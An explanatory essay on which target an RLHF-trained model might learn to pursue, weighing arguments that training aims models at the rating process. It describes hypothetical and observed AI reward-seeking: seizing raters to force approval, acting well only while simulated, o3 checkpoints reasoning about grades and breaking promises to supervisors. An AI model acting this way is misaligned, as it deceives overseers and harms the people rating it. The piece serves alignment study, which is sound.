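# What a model trained on human ratings could learn to pursue: the label, the labeler, informed approval, reflective approval or human values

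## How a human rating becomes a training signal, and five things it could stand for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it when they cannot write a formula for what they want but people can recognize it in an example, such as a clear explanation or a fair summary. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) dates the popularity of the current method to 2017 and lists GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2-Chat among the models trained with it.

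A human rating is a very small piece of evidence, often a single click. Developers hope that training on ratings will produce a model that gives good answers. But a model can also earn high ratings by pursuing something that usually accompanies good answers, such as the rater's approval. A *candidate target* is anything a trained model could be pursuing that would explain its high ratings in training. There are at least five, and on most training examples a model pursuing any of them would give the same answer.

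### From a comparison to a trained model

Suppose a charity has money for one new program. It can drill wells in dry upland villages or run a mobile clinic in the valley below. A manager asks an AI system for a two-page briefing on which to fund. To train the system for requests like this, its developer has it write two briefings, one recommending the wells and the other the clinic. A labeler (a person who rates outputs, usually for pay) reads both and picks the better one.

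By this point the developer has pretrained the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text and fine-tuned it on answers that people wrote. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives a practical reason for now asking people to compare answers instead of writing more: it is often much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

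Some information is lost as soon as the labeler answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early Anthropic project in which labelers marked their preference on an eight-point scale. The developers then reduced each mark to a binary signal, so training treated "far better" and "slightly better" the same. The choice is also relative, so one briefing wins even if both are poor. The remaining record contains the request, the winner and the loser. The *label channel* is the path this record takes from the labeler to the training run, through the interface, the database and the software that reads it.

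Next the developer fits a *reward model*, a model that predicts human ratings and can therefore score outputs that no person has read. The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the winning and losing briefings, and $r$ is the reward model's score. If two briefings have equal scores, the labeler is equally likely to pick either. If the scores differ by 1, the chance that the labeler picks the higher-scoring briefing is 73%, and if they differ by 2, it is 88%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice, they often build the reward model by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single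 number.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so comparisons determine only relative scores, as Liu and colleagues point out. Adding ten to the score of every possible answer to a request would not change how well the scores fit the comparisons.

In the last step, the reward model stands in for the labeler. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes new briefings, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring briefings more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy's outputs move away from the starting model's, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The reward model only approximates the labeler's judgments, and a policy that moves too far from the starting model may begin to exploit its errors. The cycle then repeats with comparisons of the newer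 model's outputs. Lambert notes that Meta collected its preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

### How much of the rating people still do

People no longer make all of these comparisons, and probably don't make most of them. In *Lecture 7* of the course that goes with his textbook, Lambert says AI feedback "became the default" after some early debate. Cost was one obvious reason. He estimates that one human preference costs between $1 and $10 or more, while one from an AI grader costs less than a cent.

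In constitutional AI, the version Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, and a model reads two answers and picks the one that fits the principles better. The rest of the pipeline stays the same. A newer variant uses rubrics, which are checklists for one request. A rubric for the charity briefing might require the cost per person of both programs and give some extra credit for clear organization. Often a model writes the rubric too. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the production systems that appear to use such criteria, though their developers only partly document the practice.

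Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Human ratings still seem to be important. Leading labs treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, Lambert reports, and research on mixing the two sources supports sending the hard comparisons to people and most of the rest to AI. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, write that human feedback "continues to play a central role" beside data that developers generate from written specifications. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes post-training that aims at the values in Claude's constitution, and lists preference selection among the jobs of the company's crowd workers.

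An AI grader adds steps to the process behind each rating. Someone writes the principles, a model interprets them, and software stores the verdict. Lambert passes on a rule of thumb that human preference data are noisy but not very biased, while AI preference data have little noise and more bias. Bias is the greater worry for what a model could learn to pursue because, unlike random errors, it creates a pattern the model can learn. One known bias of AI graders is that they rate their own writing too highly.

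### Five candidate targets

Casper and colleagues write a rating as a function of the labeler, the example they see, and random noise. The function has no input for which program would do more for the villages, so that affects the rating only as far as the labeler has noticed it. A model trained on such ratings could therefore learn to pursue any of several targets.

The *recorded label* is the rating as stored and used in training. A model with this target would try to get the wells briefing recorded as the winner, no matter how. The reward model's score also counts as a recorded label, because the policy trains on it.

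The *labeler's actual output* is the rating that a particular person gives, with her knowledge, habits and mistakes. Lambert mentions several habits that turn up in preference data, including a tendency to favor long answers and flattery and to judge an answer by its opening. "The labeler" stands for a selected group of people, and the ratings also depend on who they are. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI reported that about half of its labelers on one project were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and it chose labelers partly for their agreement with its own researchers. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with the survey answers of 60 demographic groups in the United States. The models matched some groups better than others, and the order of the groups was similar across models.

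*Informed approval* is the rating the same person would give if she knew the relevant facts and her values stayed the same. It is close to one of the goals that *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes, which is what a person would want an AI system to do if she were rational and informed. If the wells briefing relies on a wrong cost figure, informed approval is the rating she would give if she knew the correct figure.

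*Reflective approval* is what she would endorse after an idealized process of reflection, which may revise her values as well as her beliefs. Philosophers disagree about what that process involves. An example from Sharma and colleagues illustrates the limit of informed approval. Someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might wrongly convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, in which case she lacks a fact. But she might also know all about the forest and still slide, under the pressure of the conversation, into a view about economic need that is not really hers, and more facts would not fix that.

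*Human values* are what actually matters to or for people. For the charity, this means which program does more good, counting everyone it affects, which is presumably what the manager wanted to know.

In the five situations below, "yes" means that the target ranks the wells briefing above the clinic briefing.

| Situation | Recorded label | Labeler's actual output | Informed approval | Reflective approval | Human values |
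|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary briefing.** The figures are right and the wells are the better program. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Rating stored wrongly.** The labeler rightly picks the clinic briefing, and a software fault stores the opposite. | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| **False figure.** The wells briefing gives a cost of $30 a person. The true cost is $300, and the labeler has no means of checking. | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
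| **Priority she would drop.** All figures are right. The labeler goes by the number of people reached, however little each one gains. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **People she would never consider.** The wells will empty an aquifer that people living there in sixty years will need. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, unless values just are what she would endorse |

In the case of the dropped priority, the labeler makes no factual mistake. Suppose the wells would spare 6,000 people a few minutes' walk a day, the clinic would treat 400 gravely ill children a year, and she knows both numbers. She prefers the wells because 6,000 is more than 400, but given time to think, she would abandon that way of counting. In the aquifer case, she knows the water will run out but counts only people now alive, and no reflection that starts from her outlook would lead her to count anyone else. Gabriel argues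 that an appeal to human interests does not by itself settle the claims of people not yet born, because it needs a further principle about whose interests count.

These cases are invented, but researchers have observed similar ones. Casper and colleagues cite a robotic hand trained to grasp an object using people's ratings of two-dimensional images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because the labelers could not distinguish this from grasping. In feedback from users of Claude.ai, Sharma and colleagues found above-baseline thumbs-up rates for conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They measured potential harm, and some users may simply like to defer, but the result is what one would expect if approval in the moment and considered approval differ in everyday use.

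According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, preferences became the core of RLHF when the alignment community was looking for ways to optimize for complicated objectives such as human values. The reasoning from a click to human values involves all five targets. The stored label is evidence of what the labeler chose. Her choice is evidence of what she would choose if she knew the facts, which is evidence of what she would endorse on reflection, and her reflective endorsement is evidence of what matters. The targets are nested in the sense that each is meant to be evidence of the next. A developer who collects labels in the hope of a model that does good relies on all of these inferences.

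A briefing can meet one target and miss the next, or the reverse. If a software fault records an unfavorable label for an ordinary briefing on the wells, the briefing fails on the label but still meets the other four targets. Errors can also cancel out. A false figure in a briefing might lead the labeler to fund the wells when they are in fact the better choice, for reasons that she hasn't noticed and the briefing doesn't mention.

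Only some parts of this chain are actual events. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, imagines an AI system that has to learn what a strawberry is from a person who presses a button whenever she sees one on a pedestal. The strawberry causes a perception, which causes a judgment, which causes a button press. The labeler's actual output and the recorded label are events of this kind. Informed approval and reflective approval are facts about what the labeler would do if she knew the true cost of the wells or had years to think about headcounts. She had neither the information nor the time, so a database of ratings doesn't contain these facts.

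Whether the last link, from reflective approval to human values, can fail depends on one's theory of value. On the view that Gabriel takes from Hume, someone can be fully informed and reason soundly about means while pursuing any ends, including harmful ones. Kant, and more recently Parfit and Sen, held that reason also bears on which ends are worth having. If they are right, and if idealized reflection follows reason fully, then reflective approval and human values coincide, and the aquifer case as described could not arise. The two also coincide for someone who thinks that nothing matters except what people would endorse on reflection, although that person still has to say whose reflection counts. A realist, who thinks values are facts that do not depend on anyone's endorsement, can hold that the two differ. On any of these views, as Gabriel points out, developers can in practice align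 a system only with some set of beliefs about value, never with value itself.

### Why ratings cannot separate targets that agree

Suppose that a developer trains a model only on ordinary briefings, where all five targets agree. The ratings cannot show which target the model has come to pursue. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of the recorded choices depends only on the score gaps for the pairs in the training set. If a scoring rule that tracks the labeler's actual output and one that tracks human values give the same gaps on all those pairs, they make the recorded choices equally probable, and even a hundred times as many comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish them. Yet the two rules may differ by any amount on a briefing with a false figure in it. As Gabriel explains, Ng and Russell used the term "degeneracy" for a similar difficulty in inferring people's goals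 from their behavior, where a large set of reward functions makes the same behavior optimal.

In Yudkowsky's strawberry example, several concepts other than "strawberry" also fit the training examples well. The system might learn to pick out objects from strawberry farms, objects that make the observer think of strawberries, or any chain of events that ends with the button being pressed. These concepts diverge once the system can make a convincing plastic strawberry or press the button itself. Running the experiment does not expose the error, because the observer sees the plastic strawberry and presses the button, which appears to confirm what the system learned.

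Adding *separating cases*, situations in which two targets rank the available actions differently, can fix this only if the labels on those cases are right by the standard the developer cares about. If the same labeler sees the briefing with the $30 figure, she approves of it, so her label supports her actual output as the target and counts against informed approval. To get evidence for informed approval, the developer needs a labeler who knows that the cost is $300. The headcount case needs a labeler who has already reflected, and the aquifer case needs one with an entirely different outlook. Faults in the label channel also support the actual label as the target. In Yudkowsky's example, the observer slips on a banana peel and hits the button when a scarf is on the pedestal. A theory about what makes the button go down can explain that press, but no theory about strawberries can.

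Real preference data probably contain such cases, but they are hard to spot. With a typical score gap of 2, the formula implies that labelers prefer the lower-scoring answer in about 12 of every 100 comparisons. If undetected false figures change the result of one comparison in 100, those changes can't be told apart from the ordinary reversals unless someone already knows which figures are false. So the target the model learns must depend largely on something besides the ratings. The likely candidates are what the model learned in pretraining and which kinds of rule the training procedure finds most easily, and researchers disagree about which target these favor.

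### Having a concept and pursuing it

Pretraining gives a language model some grasp of all five targets before any labeler has seen an output. A current model can give sensible, different answers when asked which briefing a hurried labeler would pick and which she would pick if she knew the true cost of the wells, so it has both concepts. But this doesn't determine which of them, if either, guides the briefings it writes, just as a doctor may know what a patient hopes to hear and tell him something else.

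A model pursues a target when its choices follow that target across situations. If the situation changes so that the target ranks a different option first, the model's choice changes too. A test of pursuit therefore needs a separating case, in which the possible targets favor different options, and a record of what the model did in it. Interviewing the model is not enough, because it could describe informed approval perfectly and still write what the labeler likes. Finding a representation of the labeler's approval inside the network would not be enough either, because a model that aims at accuracy could also use one, for instance to present an unwelcome figure tactfully. Experiments that give a model conflicting beliefs about what its grader rewards and what the people behind the grader want come closer to testing pursuit. High ratings do not require a target, since a policy with only a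 habit of quoting costs and keeping paragraphs short would do well on ordinary briefings.

The distinction also matters for timing, because a model cannot pursue a target as such before it has the concept. Yudkowsky considers a system that understands strawberries during development but understands the observer's psychology only later. That system could pursue the rival target only at the later stage, when its developers may have stopped looking for it. A language model, by contrast, can have the concepts it would need to pursue the recorded label before the first comparison, because its pretraining text contains a great deal about labelers, reward models and databases.

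## The view that training aims a model at the rating process

If the ratings fit several targets equally well, something else must determine which one the model learns to pursue. On one view, labelers' mistakes determine this by pushing the model toward the rating process, meaning the labeler and the label channel together. Whenever a labeler makes a mistake, a model that pursues the rating scores better than one that pursues what she was trying to judge. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has given the fullest argument for this view, building on two earlier pieces by Eliezer Yudkowsky.

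### From the strawberry to the button

In the strawberry example, each press of the button follows a long chain of causes. A farm grows a strawberry, and a person whom Yudkowsky calls User1 carries it to the pedestal. The observer, User2, sees it, takes it for a strawberry and presses the button. The developers want the system to learn one link in the middle, that there is a strawberry on the pedestal, but it could learn any of the others instead.

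The later links have an advantage because they fit the labels better. Suppose User2 labels 1,000 objects. She gets 990 right, takes eight plastic strawberries for real ones, and twice hits the button by accident. The concept "strawberry" predicts 990 of her labels. "Whatever User2 takes for a strawberry" predicts 998, and "whatever gets the button pressed" could predict all 1,000 if the learner has information about what caused the accidents. The later concepts predict ordinary cases equally well, since strawberries are still the usual reason for a press. Yudkowsky concludes that if a learner models enough of the chain and optimizes purely for predictive accuracy, its best model of the labels will always be whatever gets the button pressed.

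With a small data set, a learner could keep the simple concept and treat the ten odd labels as exceptions. Listing which 10 of 1,000 labels break the rule takes about 78 bits of information, so a concept that explains all ten saves space only if it takes fewer than 78 extra bits to represent. With a million labels and the same error rate, the list takes about 81,000 bits, while the concept takes no more than before. Neural networks follow this reasoning only loosely, but it suggests that more data of the same kind favors the later links. A language model also learns about labelers in pretraining, so it already has much of what it needs to represent the concept.

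Yudkowsky considers forbidding the system to refer to User2 when it explains the labels. He worries that it might instead learn a very complicated property of the object on the pedestal that amounts to "looks like a strawberry to User2", because that property would still predict the labels better than whether the object is a strawberry. Hiring a User3 to overrule User2 when a fake fools her doesn't solve this, because User3 can be fooled too. Still, he does not think the problem is impossible. Developers might, for example, stop the strawberry concept from growing more complex once the system has learned it well enough. He suggests trying such ideas on a toy problem in which a simulated observer makes regular mistakes and the system can press the button itself.

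In RLHF, the reward model fits the labels, so the argument applies most directly to it and gives a reason to expect it to score plastic strawberries highly. The argument does not establish whether the policy, which is a different model, comes to pursue high ratings.

### Errors that a good learner will copy

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 20, he argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", and that a system that learns faithfully from their answers will learn the errors too.

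Random errors do not have this effect. If labelers hit the wrong key in one comparison out of twenty, the best predictor of their choices still ranks the better briefing first, because nothing in the charity briefings predicts when they will slip. But if labelers believe every cost figure they can't check, the best predictor gives higher scores to briefings with falsely low figures. (The human simulator problem, in which a model reports what a person would believe instead of what is true, starts from the same fact.) Yudkowsky stresses that the errors come from the way people answer and not from a defect in the learner, so a better learner would copy them more exactly.

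There is some evidence that the errors are regular, such as labelers' taste for length and flattery. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) describes a method for finding more biases. A language model reads sample answers with their scores and suggests what the reward model might favor. The researchers test each suggestion, and another language model then proposes variations on the candidates. A bias that can be stated in one plain English sentence has a short description, and a policy could presumably learn it too. But it need not come from the labelers, because a reward model can also pick up a bias from the way developers fit it.

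In item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that if a system perfectly learned and maximized the thing that human rewards refer to, the people giving the rewards would die. He does not expect training to produce that aim. In item 16, he argues that training hard on an exact objective doesn't put that objective inside the system. For example, evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness but produced humans who mostly pursue other things. He adds in item 19 that developers have no known way to point a system at particular things in the world, rather than at fairly shallow functions of its inputs and rewards. So item 20 supports a claim about what predicts ratings, but the view needs another argument to connect that claim to what a model pursues.

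### Why pursuing the rating earns more

That argument comes from Wentworth and Tyre (2023), in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written dialogue in which Eli Tyre asks why item 20 should be true. Wentworth pictures an AI system that searches for plans and ranks them by one of its own concepts. He expects such a system to have a roughly human concept of happiness, which it would pick up even without labels. But if developers train it hard on human ratings of happiness, he expects the search to use a different concept, the system's idea of the process that produces the ratings. His reason is simple. In any training case where the two differ, the system gets more reward by pursuing high ratings than by pursuing happiness. (Yudkowsky, he thinks, would expect the system to end up with some alien concept instead.)

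Wentworth thinks they differ constantly, in ordinary ways. How happy people say they are during an activity doesn't closely match how happy they predicted they would be or later remember being. Someone might spend 95% of a day at a theme park standing in line, but the lines make up only about 30% of the memory. People also underestimate how much a long commute will affect them. A reader commenting on the dialogue adds that most people, asked how much we should be willing to spend to save one child from leukemia, will give the good-sounding answer that there is no limit. A system that took this literally would have no money left for anyone else.

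In a toy calculation, a small difference in reward can eventually let one aim displace another almost entirely. Suppose labelers make a predictable mistake in 2 comparisons out of 100, and training only shifts weight between two complete aims, high ratings and informed approval. The reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If each round of training multiplies an aim's weight by $e$ raised to its average reward, the odds move toward high ratings by about 2% a round. If the high-ratings aim started with 1% of the weight, it would have half after about 230 rounds and 99% after about 460. If the mistakes were ten times rarer, it would still reach those shares, but would take ten times as long.

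Real training stops after a limited time and does not choose between complete aims. Suppose a model cares about accuracy but has picked up the bad habit of choosing the lowest available estimate whenever the labeler can't check a figure. On the charity briefings, it would win the same comparisons as a model that cares only about ratings. The higher-reward argument counts against a model that pursues informed approval without exception, but it gives no reason to expect one of these two models rather than the other. Wentworth's conclusion that training aims a model at the rating process depends on labelers' errors being so varied that a general picture of the labeler is easier to learn than a collection of habits.

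No policy can get higher ratings than one that always picks the highest-rated available option. That step of the argument is true by definition, but the other premises are empirical. Labelers must make systematic mistakes during training that the model can predict. The model must have some picture of the rating process while training is still shaping its aims, and it must choose actions by searching for what serves an aim. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) makes a similar point about reward in general. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely, but this doesn't determine what goals, if any, the model ends up with. He still considers something close to reward a natural first guess, because it would lead to highly rewarded behavior and because training can find and penalize goals, such as curiosity, that easily lead to less-rewarded behavior.

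The pressure toward ratings would disappear if the raters knew everything, because ratings and happiness would then never differ in training. Wentworth notes that the system could still learn to pursue either one, depending on something like a preference for simpler concepts. Tyre asks whether it would be enough for the raters to know everything the AI knows. Wentworth answers "maybe", because a system might cause harm through consequences it never thinks about.

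### Simulated raters and real ones

Tyre doubts that a trained system would do anything drastic, such as seizing its raters and locking them into suits that force them to give a thumbs-up. Tyre argues that developers would anticipate this, give the system the chance to do it in a simulation, and give it a terrible score if it did. Wentworth replies that such a test might not teach the system what the developers want.

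Suppose the system knows how its training works, including that part of it is simulated. When it gets the chance to put the simulated raters into the suits, it works out that the actual raters, who are watching from outside, would rate this badly, so it leaves the simulated raters alone. The actual raters give it a good rating, and training strengthens the reasoning behind the choice. Later, outside the simulation, the system gets the same chance with the actual raters. Putting them into the suits would make their ratings excellent, so it does. In both cases it followed the rule of doing whatever gets the best actual ratings. Training didn't change this rule because it led to the right behavior in every simulated test.

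Wentworth points out that this story works even if the system cares only about its reward in the current episode, the stretch of activity that training scores as a unit. The system has no long-term plan, and it does not lie to anyone during training or wait for a chance to act. It differs from what Carlsmith calls a schemer, a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later. Real models have sometimes written down aims this narrow. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, quotes a training checkpoint of the company's o3 model that had to decide what to tell a fictional safety review board. It reasoned that "we only care about grade for this conversation". One excerpt can't show how common such aims are, and o3 was only deciding how to answer a survey.

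The story requires the system to recognize when it has left the simulation. If it can't tell, it may keep behaving well in case someone outside is still watching.

A model that pursues good ratings could also behave differently depending on what counts as a good rating. Carlsmith distinguishes a model that pursues the rating it will actually get from one that pursues the rating evaluators of a certain year would have given its action. The suits are useless to the second model, because the raters as they were during training would still have condemned them. He thinks the second model is less likely, since developers change their rating process over time and a model that stuck to the old one would lose reward. Even a model that pursues actual ratings might be aimed at the sensors, the raters' judgments or the numbers in a database, and Wentworth sketches a different extreme outcome for each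 of several such targets.

### Whether simple prohibitions come first

Tyre's main objection is about the order in which a system learns things. Early in training, it has no clear picture of how people rate it. It learns that particular actions are good or bad and makes scattered attempts to generalize. "Don't hurt the humans" is a much simpler idea than a detailed model of the rating process, so the system could learn it first. Even if the system later came to care about ratings, the earlier prohibition might keep it from using the suits.

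Tyre acknowledges that the prohibition has to generalize by the right amount. A system that has learned only not to stab people with pine-handled knives may stab someone with a birch-handled one. If it generalizes so far that it treats every example as evidence about the rating process, it loses the prohibition. Tyre needs it to learn something in between, like respect for people's bodies. He also wonders whether a system with such a value might protect it by making the errors that raters reward, so that training leaves the value alone. He admits this scenario is bizarre.

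Wentworth accepts that a system may learn prohibitions of this kind, but he compares them to instincts, which link a situation directly to a response. A system can instead model the world and search for plans that serve some concept, and he thinks a system is general roughly to the extent that it does this. He suggests that humans have many instincts because they are about the least general intelligence that could take over the world. An AI that developers keep training beyond that point would rely on instincts less. He makes an exception for a system that becomes able to improve itself only after deployment, which might be as much of a jumble as people are.

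Tyre is only partly persuaded. GPT-4 seemed to him fairly general, yet more like a pile of overlapping heuristics than a planner. He also points out that evolution selected people for genetic fitness, but they came to care about social status, which now guides their careers in societies very different from the ones they evolved in.

The status example points to a gap in Wentworth's answer. People make long and original plans to satisfy their concern for status, so it is not a reflex. A general planner can therefore pursue an aim that differs from what selection rewarded, and respect for people's bodies could be such an aim. Wentworth's answer requires later training to wear that aim away. His higher-reward argument explains how this could happen to an aim that lowers the system's ratings, but a ban on seizing raters doesn't lower ratings in training, because every attempt there gets a bad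 score. The argument does apply to a value like strict accuracy, which lowers ratings whenever a labeler prefers a comfortable mistake. Tyre still has to deal with harmful strategies that nobody thought to train against, and an early prohibition helps with those only if it is broad enough to cover them.

Research on language models offers some evidence about the order of learning but does not settle the dispute. These models have an idea of the rating process from pretraining, but they seem to start using it only gradually. Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed o3 through part of its reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which it wrote that it might be facing such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. It also reasoned more about grading and oversight in general, on both alignment and capability tests, and OpenAI has seen the same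 rise in newer models.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether such beliefs affect what o3 does. They trained copies of two of its checkpoints on invented documents that described a conflict between what the grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership wants. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Sensitivity to the grader grew during training, as Tyre's account of the order would suggest. But these checkpoints had no safety training, so the experiment could not show whether a prohibition learned first would have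 lasted. The documents also described an automatic code grader rather than a human rater.

A discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes an observation closer to Tyre's case. When OpenAI researchers gave more capabilities training to models that already had safety training, the models' reasoning about the reward process increased too. The researchers have not studied this in depth, and the increase does not show that the earlier training stopped working. Alignment training at the end has had uneven effects. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples in a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in one with an impossible coding task. Even the large drop is hard to interpret, because OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning about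 oversight or only stopped writing that reasoning down.

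## The view that training aims a model at what the ratings stand for

A language model learns about labelers from the same text that teaches it about honesty, illness and fairness. Training on ratings might therefore lead it to pursue one of those concepts rather than the rating process. A review posted under Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) compares this to a traveler who doesn't speak the local language and points at two power outlets in turn. A listener will understand "power outlets" rather than "places to keep a screwdriver away from", although both fit, because the first concept comes to mind much more readily. The review argues that feedback could work on an AI system in a similar way. Wentworth wrote the post three years before his dialogue with Tyre, and even then he gave the whole path only about a 10% chance of working.

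### From prediction to a concept of value

Wentworth imagines a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It would predict whatever they do, so it would contain everything there is to know about their values. But nobody could use it to direct a machine toward those values without first working out which patterns of molecules amount to them. The same goes for trees in a molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest. Yet neural networks that learn by prediction often represent trees very simply, for example as one neuron or one direction in the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input).

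Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a *natural abstraction*, a concept that many different learners would form because it summarizes what is useful for prediction. Someone predicting events at a distance from a tree can ignore the position of each cell, because noise in between wipes that information out. A system with limited capacity keeps the summary and drops the rest. Wentworth thinks "human" is also a natural abstraction, and that it includes people's values roughly as "tree" includes branching patterns. Human values are a jumble of evolutionary accidents, but trees are too, and "tree" is still a natural abstraction. In 2020 he gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values.

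The next step is training on feedback. Data about what people want are at best a proxy for their values, but they might be noisy enough to be consistent with both those values and the rating process. A learner that starts from a pretrained model, however, can score well by using the representation of values it already has. Training may never lead it to model how people produced the labels, even though doing so would score slightly better. Wentworth gave this step a 10 to 20% chance, assuming that the representation exists. Multiplying the two estimates gives 7 to 14%, in line with his overall figure of about 10%. For the long run, in which AI systems design their successors, he suggested perhaps half that.

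### How wide the window is

The data have to be good enough to direct the model toward human values, but not so good that it can learn the details of the rating process. Wentworth admits that there may be no range of data quality that meets both conditions. A toy calculation shows what the limits of that range depend on.

Suppose a pretrained model already has a million concepts that might explain the labels. Picking one takes about 20 bits of information. If labelers reverse 12% of comparisons at random, each comparison supplies at most 0.47 bits, so singling out "the better briefing" takes at least 42 or so comparisons. Suppose also that labelers make a predictable mistake in 2% of comparisons, and that "what the labeler will pick" takes 100 more bits to represent. Each predictable mistake favors "what the labeler will pick" by about 2.2 bits on average, or 0.044 bits per comparison overall,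 so it takes about 2,300 comparisons to make up for the extra 100 bits. Training therefore favors "the better briefing" between about 42 and 2,300 comparisons, and "what the labeler will pick" after that.

More random noise raises both limits but doesn't make the window much wider in proportion. With 30% reversals, the limits are about 170 and 10,200. The window widens if predictable mistakes are rarer or if the labeler is harder to represent, but it would have to be much wider to include real data sets. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used two collections of about 77,000 and 850,000 comparisons. At 12% reversals, the smaller one would fall inside the window only if the concept of the labeler took about 3,400 extra bits to represent. If pretraining has already supplied that concept, it may take no extra bits, in which case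 there is no window.

Christian and colleagues also tested whether a model's starting point affects what it learns from ratings. They trained reward models from two base models, Llama and Gemma, on the same comparisons with the same settings. Each reward model then scored every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma version ranked words about love and relationships higher. On the smaller collection, the gap narrowed early in training and then stayed open. Counteracting it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and in a further test with Qwen as a third base model, that many were not enough.

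These results support Wentworth's idea that labels select among things a model has already learned. They also pose a problem for his view, because the same labels selected different priorities in different models. A developer could add data until the priorities converge, but according to the toy calculation, that much data would also teach the models the labelers' habits.

### Values and the things people value

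Wentworth later explained that his 70% estimate was for the inputs to human values being natural abstractions, and he raised it to at least 85%. The inputs are the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. Many readers had thought he meant that values themselves are a natural abstraction, but he was much less sure of that, because values vary across cultures far more than the idea of a tree does.

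This distinction weakens the argument considerably. To compare the wells with the clinic, a model needs concepts such as a village, an illness and a long walk for water, and it probably has them. But it may have no ready-made concept of how much saving 6,000 people a few minutes' walk should count against treating 400 gravely ill children. Then it has to learn the weights from the ratings, and if the labeler goes by headcount, the model will learn to do the same.

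Different models seem to organize values in similar ways. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For each value, they recorded how a model's activations differ between responses that support it and responses that oppose it, then compared these differences to see which values the model represents similarly. Across eight versions of four open models, the patterns of similarity had an average rank correlation of 0.84. The researchers call this initial evidence of a shared space of values. It is only modest evidence for natural abstraction, since the models presumably learned from much of the same human text. Two models could also represent the relationship between freedom and love in the same way but rank the two differently, as the Llama and Gemma reward models did.

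The review that mentions power outlets distinguishes two meanings of "human values." The first is what an ideal philosopher would conclude after very long reflection, which is close to reflective approval. The reviewer doubts that examples could pick this out, since he would not recognize it himself from ten examples. The second is whatever people mean when they use the words. A language model learns this usage from text whether or not it is a natural abstraction, but the usage is full of contradictions. The reviewer would expect an AI that maximized it to put on displays of virtue and group loyalty and do little to improve the world.

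### Concepts of what people say

A reader raised the main objection to Wentworth's argument. An excellent predictor might have a concept of human values, but it would also have many others, including concepts of what various groups of people say about values. Ratings are things people say, so these concepts would fit the ratings better, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that one of them fits best. Wentworth agreed, and replied that this was exactly why he expected alignment by default to fail even if he was right about natural abstractions. He said his 10 to 20% estimate basically came from this.

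Wentworth had a partial answer to a similar question. He suspected that natural abstractions are sparse, so few other concepts lie close to human values, though he had not written out the argument. This is hard to believe about opinions, because to predict text, a language model has to distinguish what an economist, a nurse and a teenager would say about the same charity. Wentworth also thought that most simple proxies would match some other concept more closely than they match human values. For example, if developers rewarded whatever people on Twitter call ethical, he expected a concept related to signaling to fit best.

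The reader who raised the objection also suggested a remedy, without much confidence in it. Developers could temporarily remove the model's concepts of what people say, which might be easier to find than its concept of true human values. Training would then have to use something else. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, have since built a method that does this for simpler concepts. They find a direction $v$ in the activations that corresponds to the unwanted concept and, throughout fine-tuning, remove the part of each activation $h$ that lies along it:

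$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v, \qquad \lVert v \rVert = 1$$

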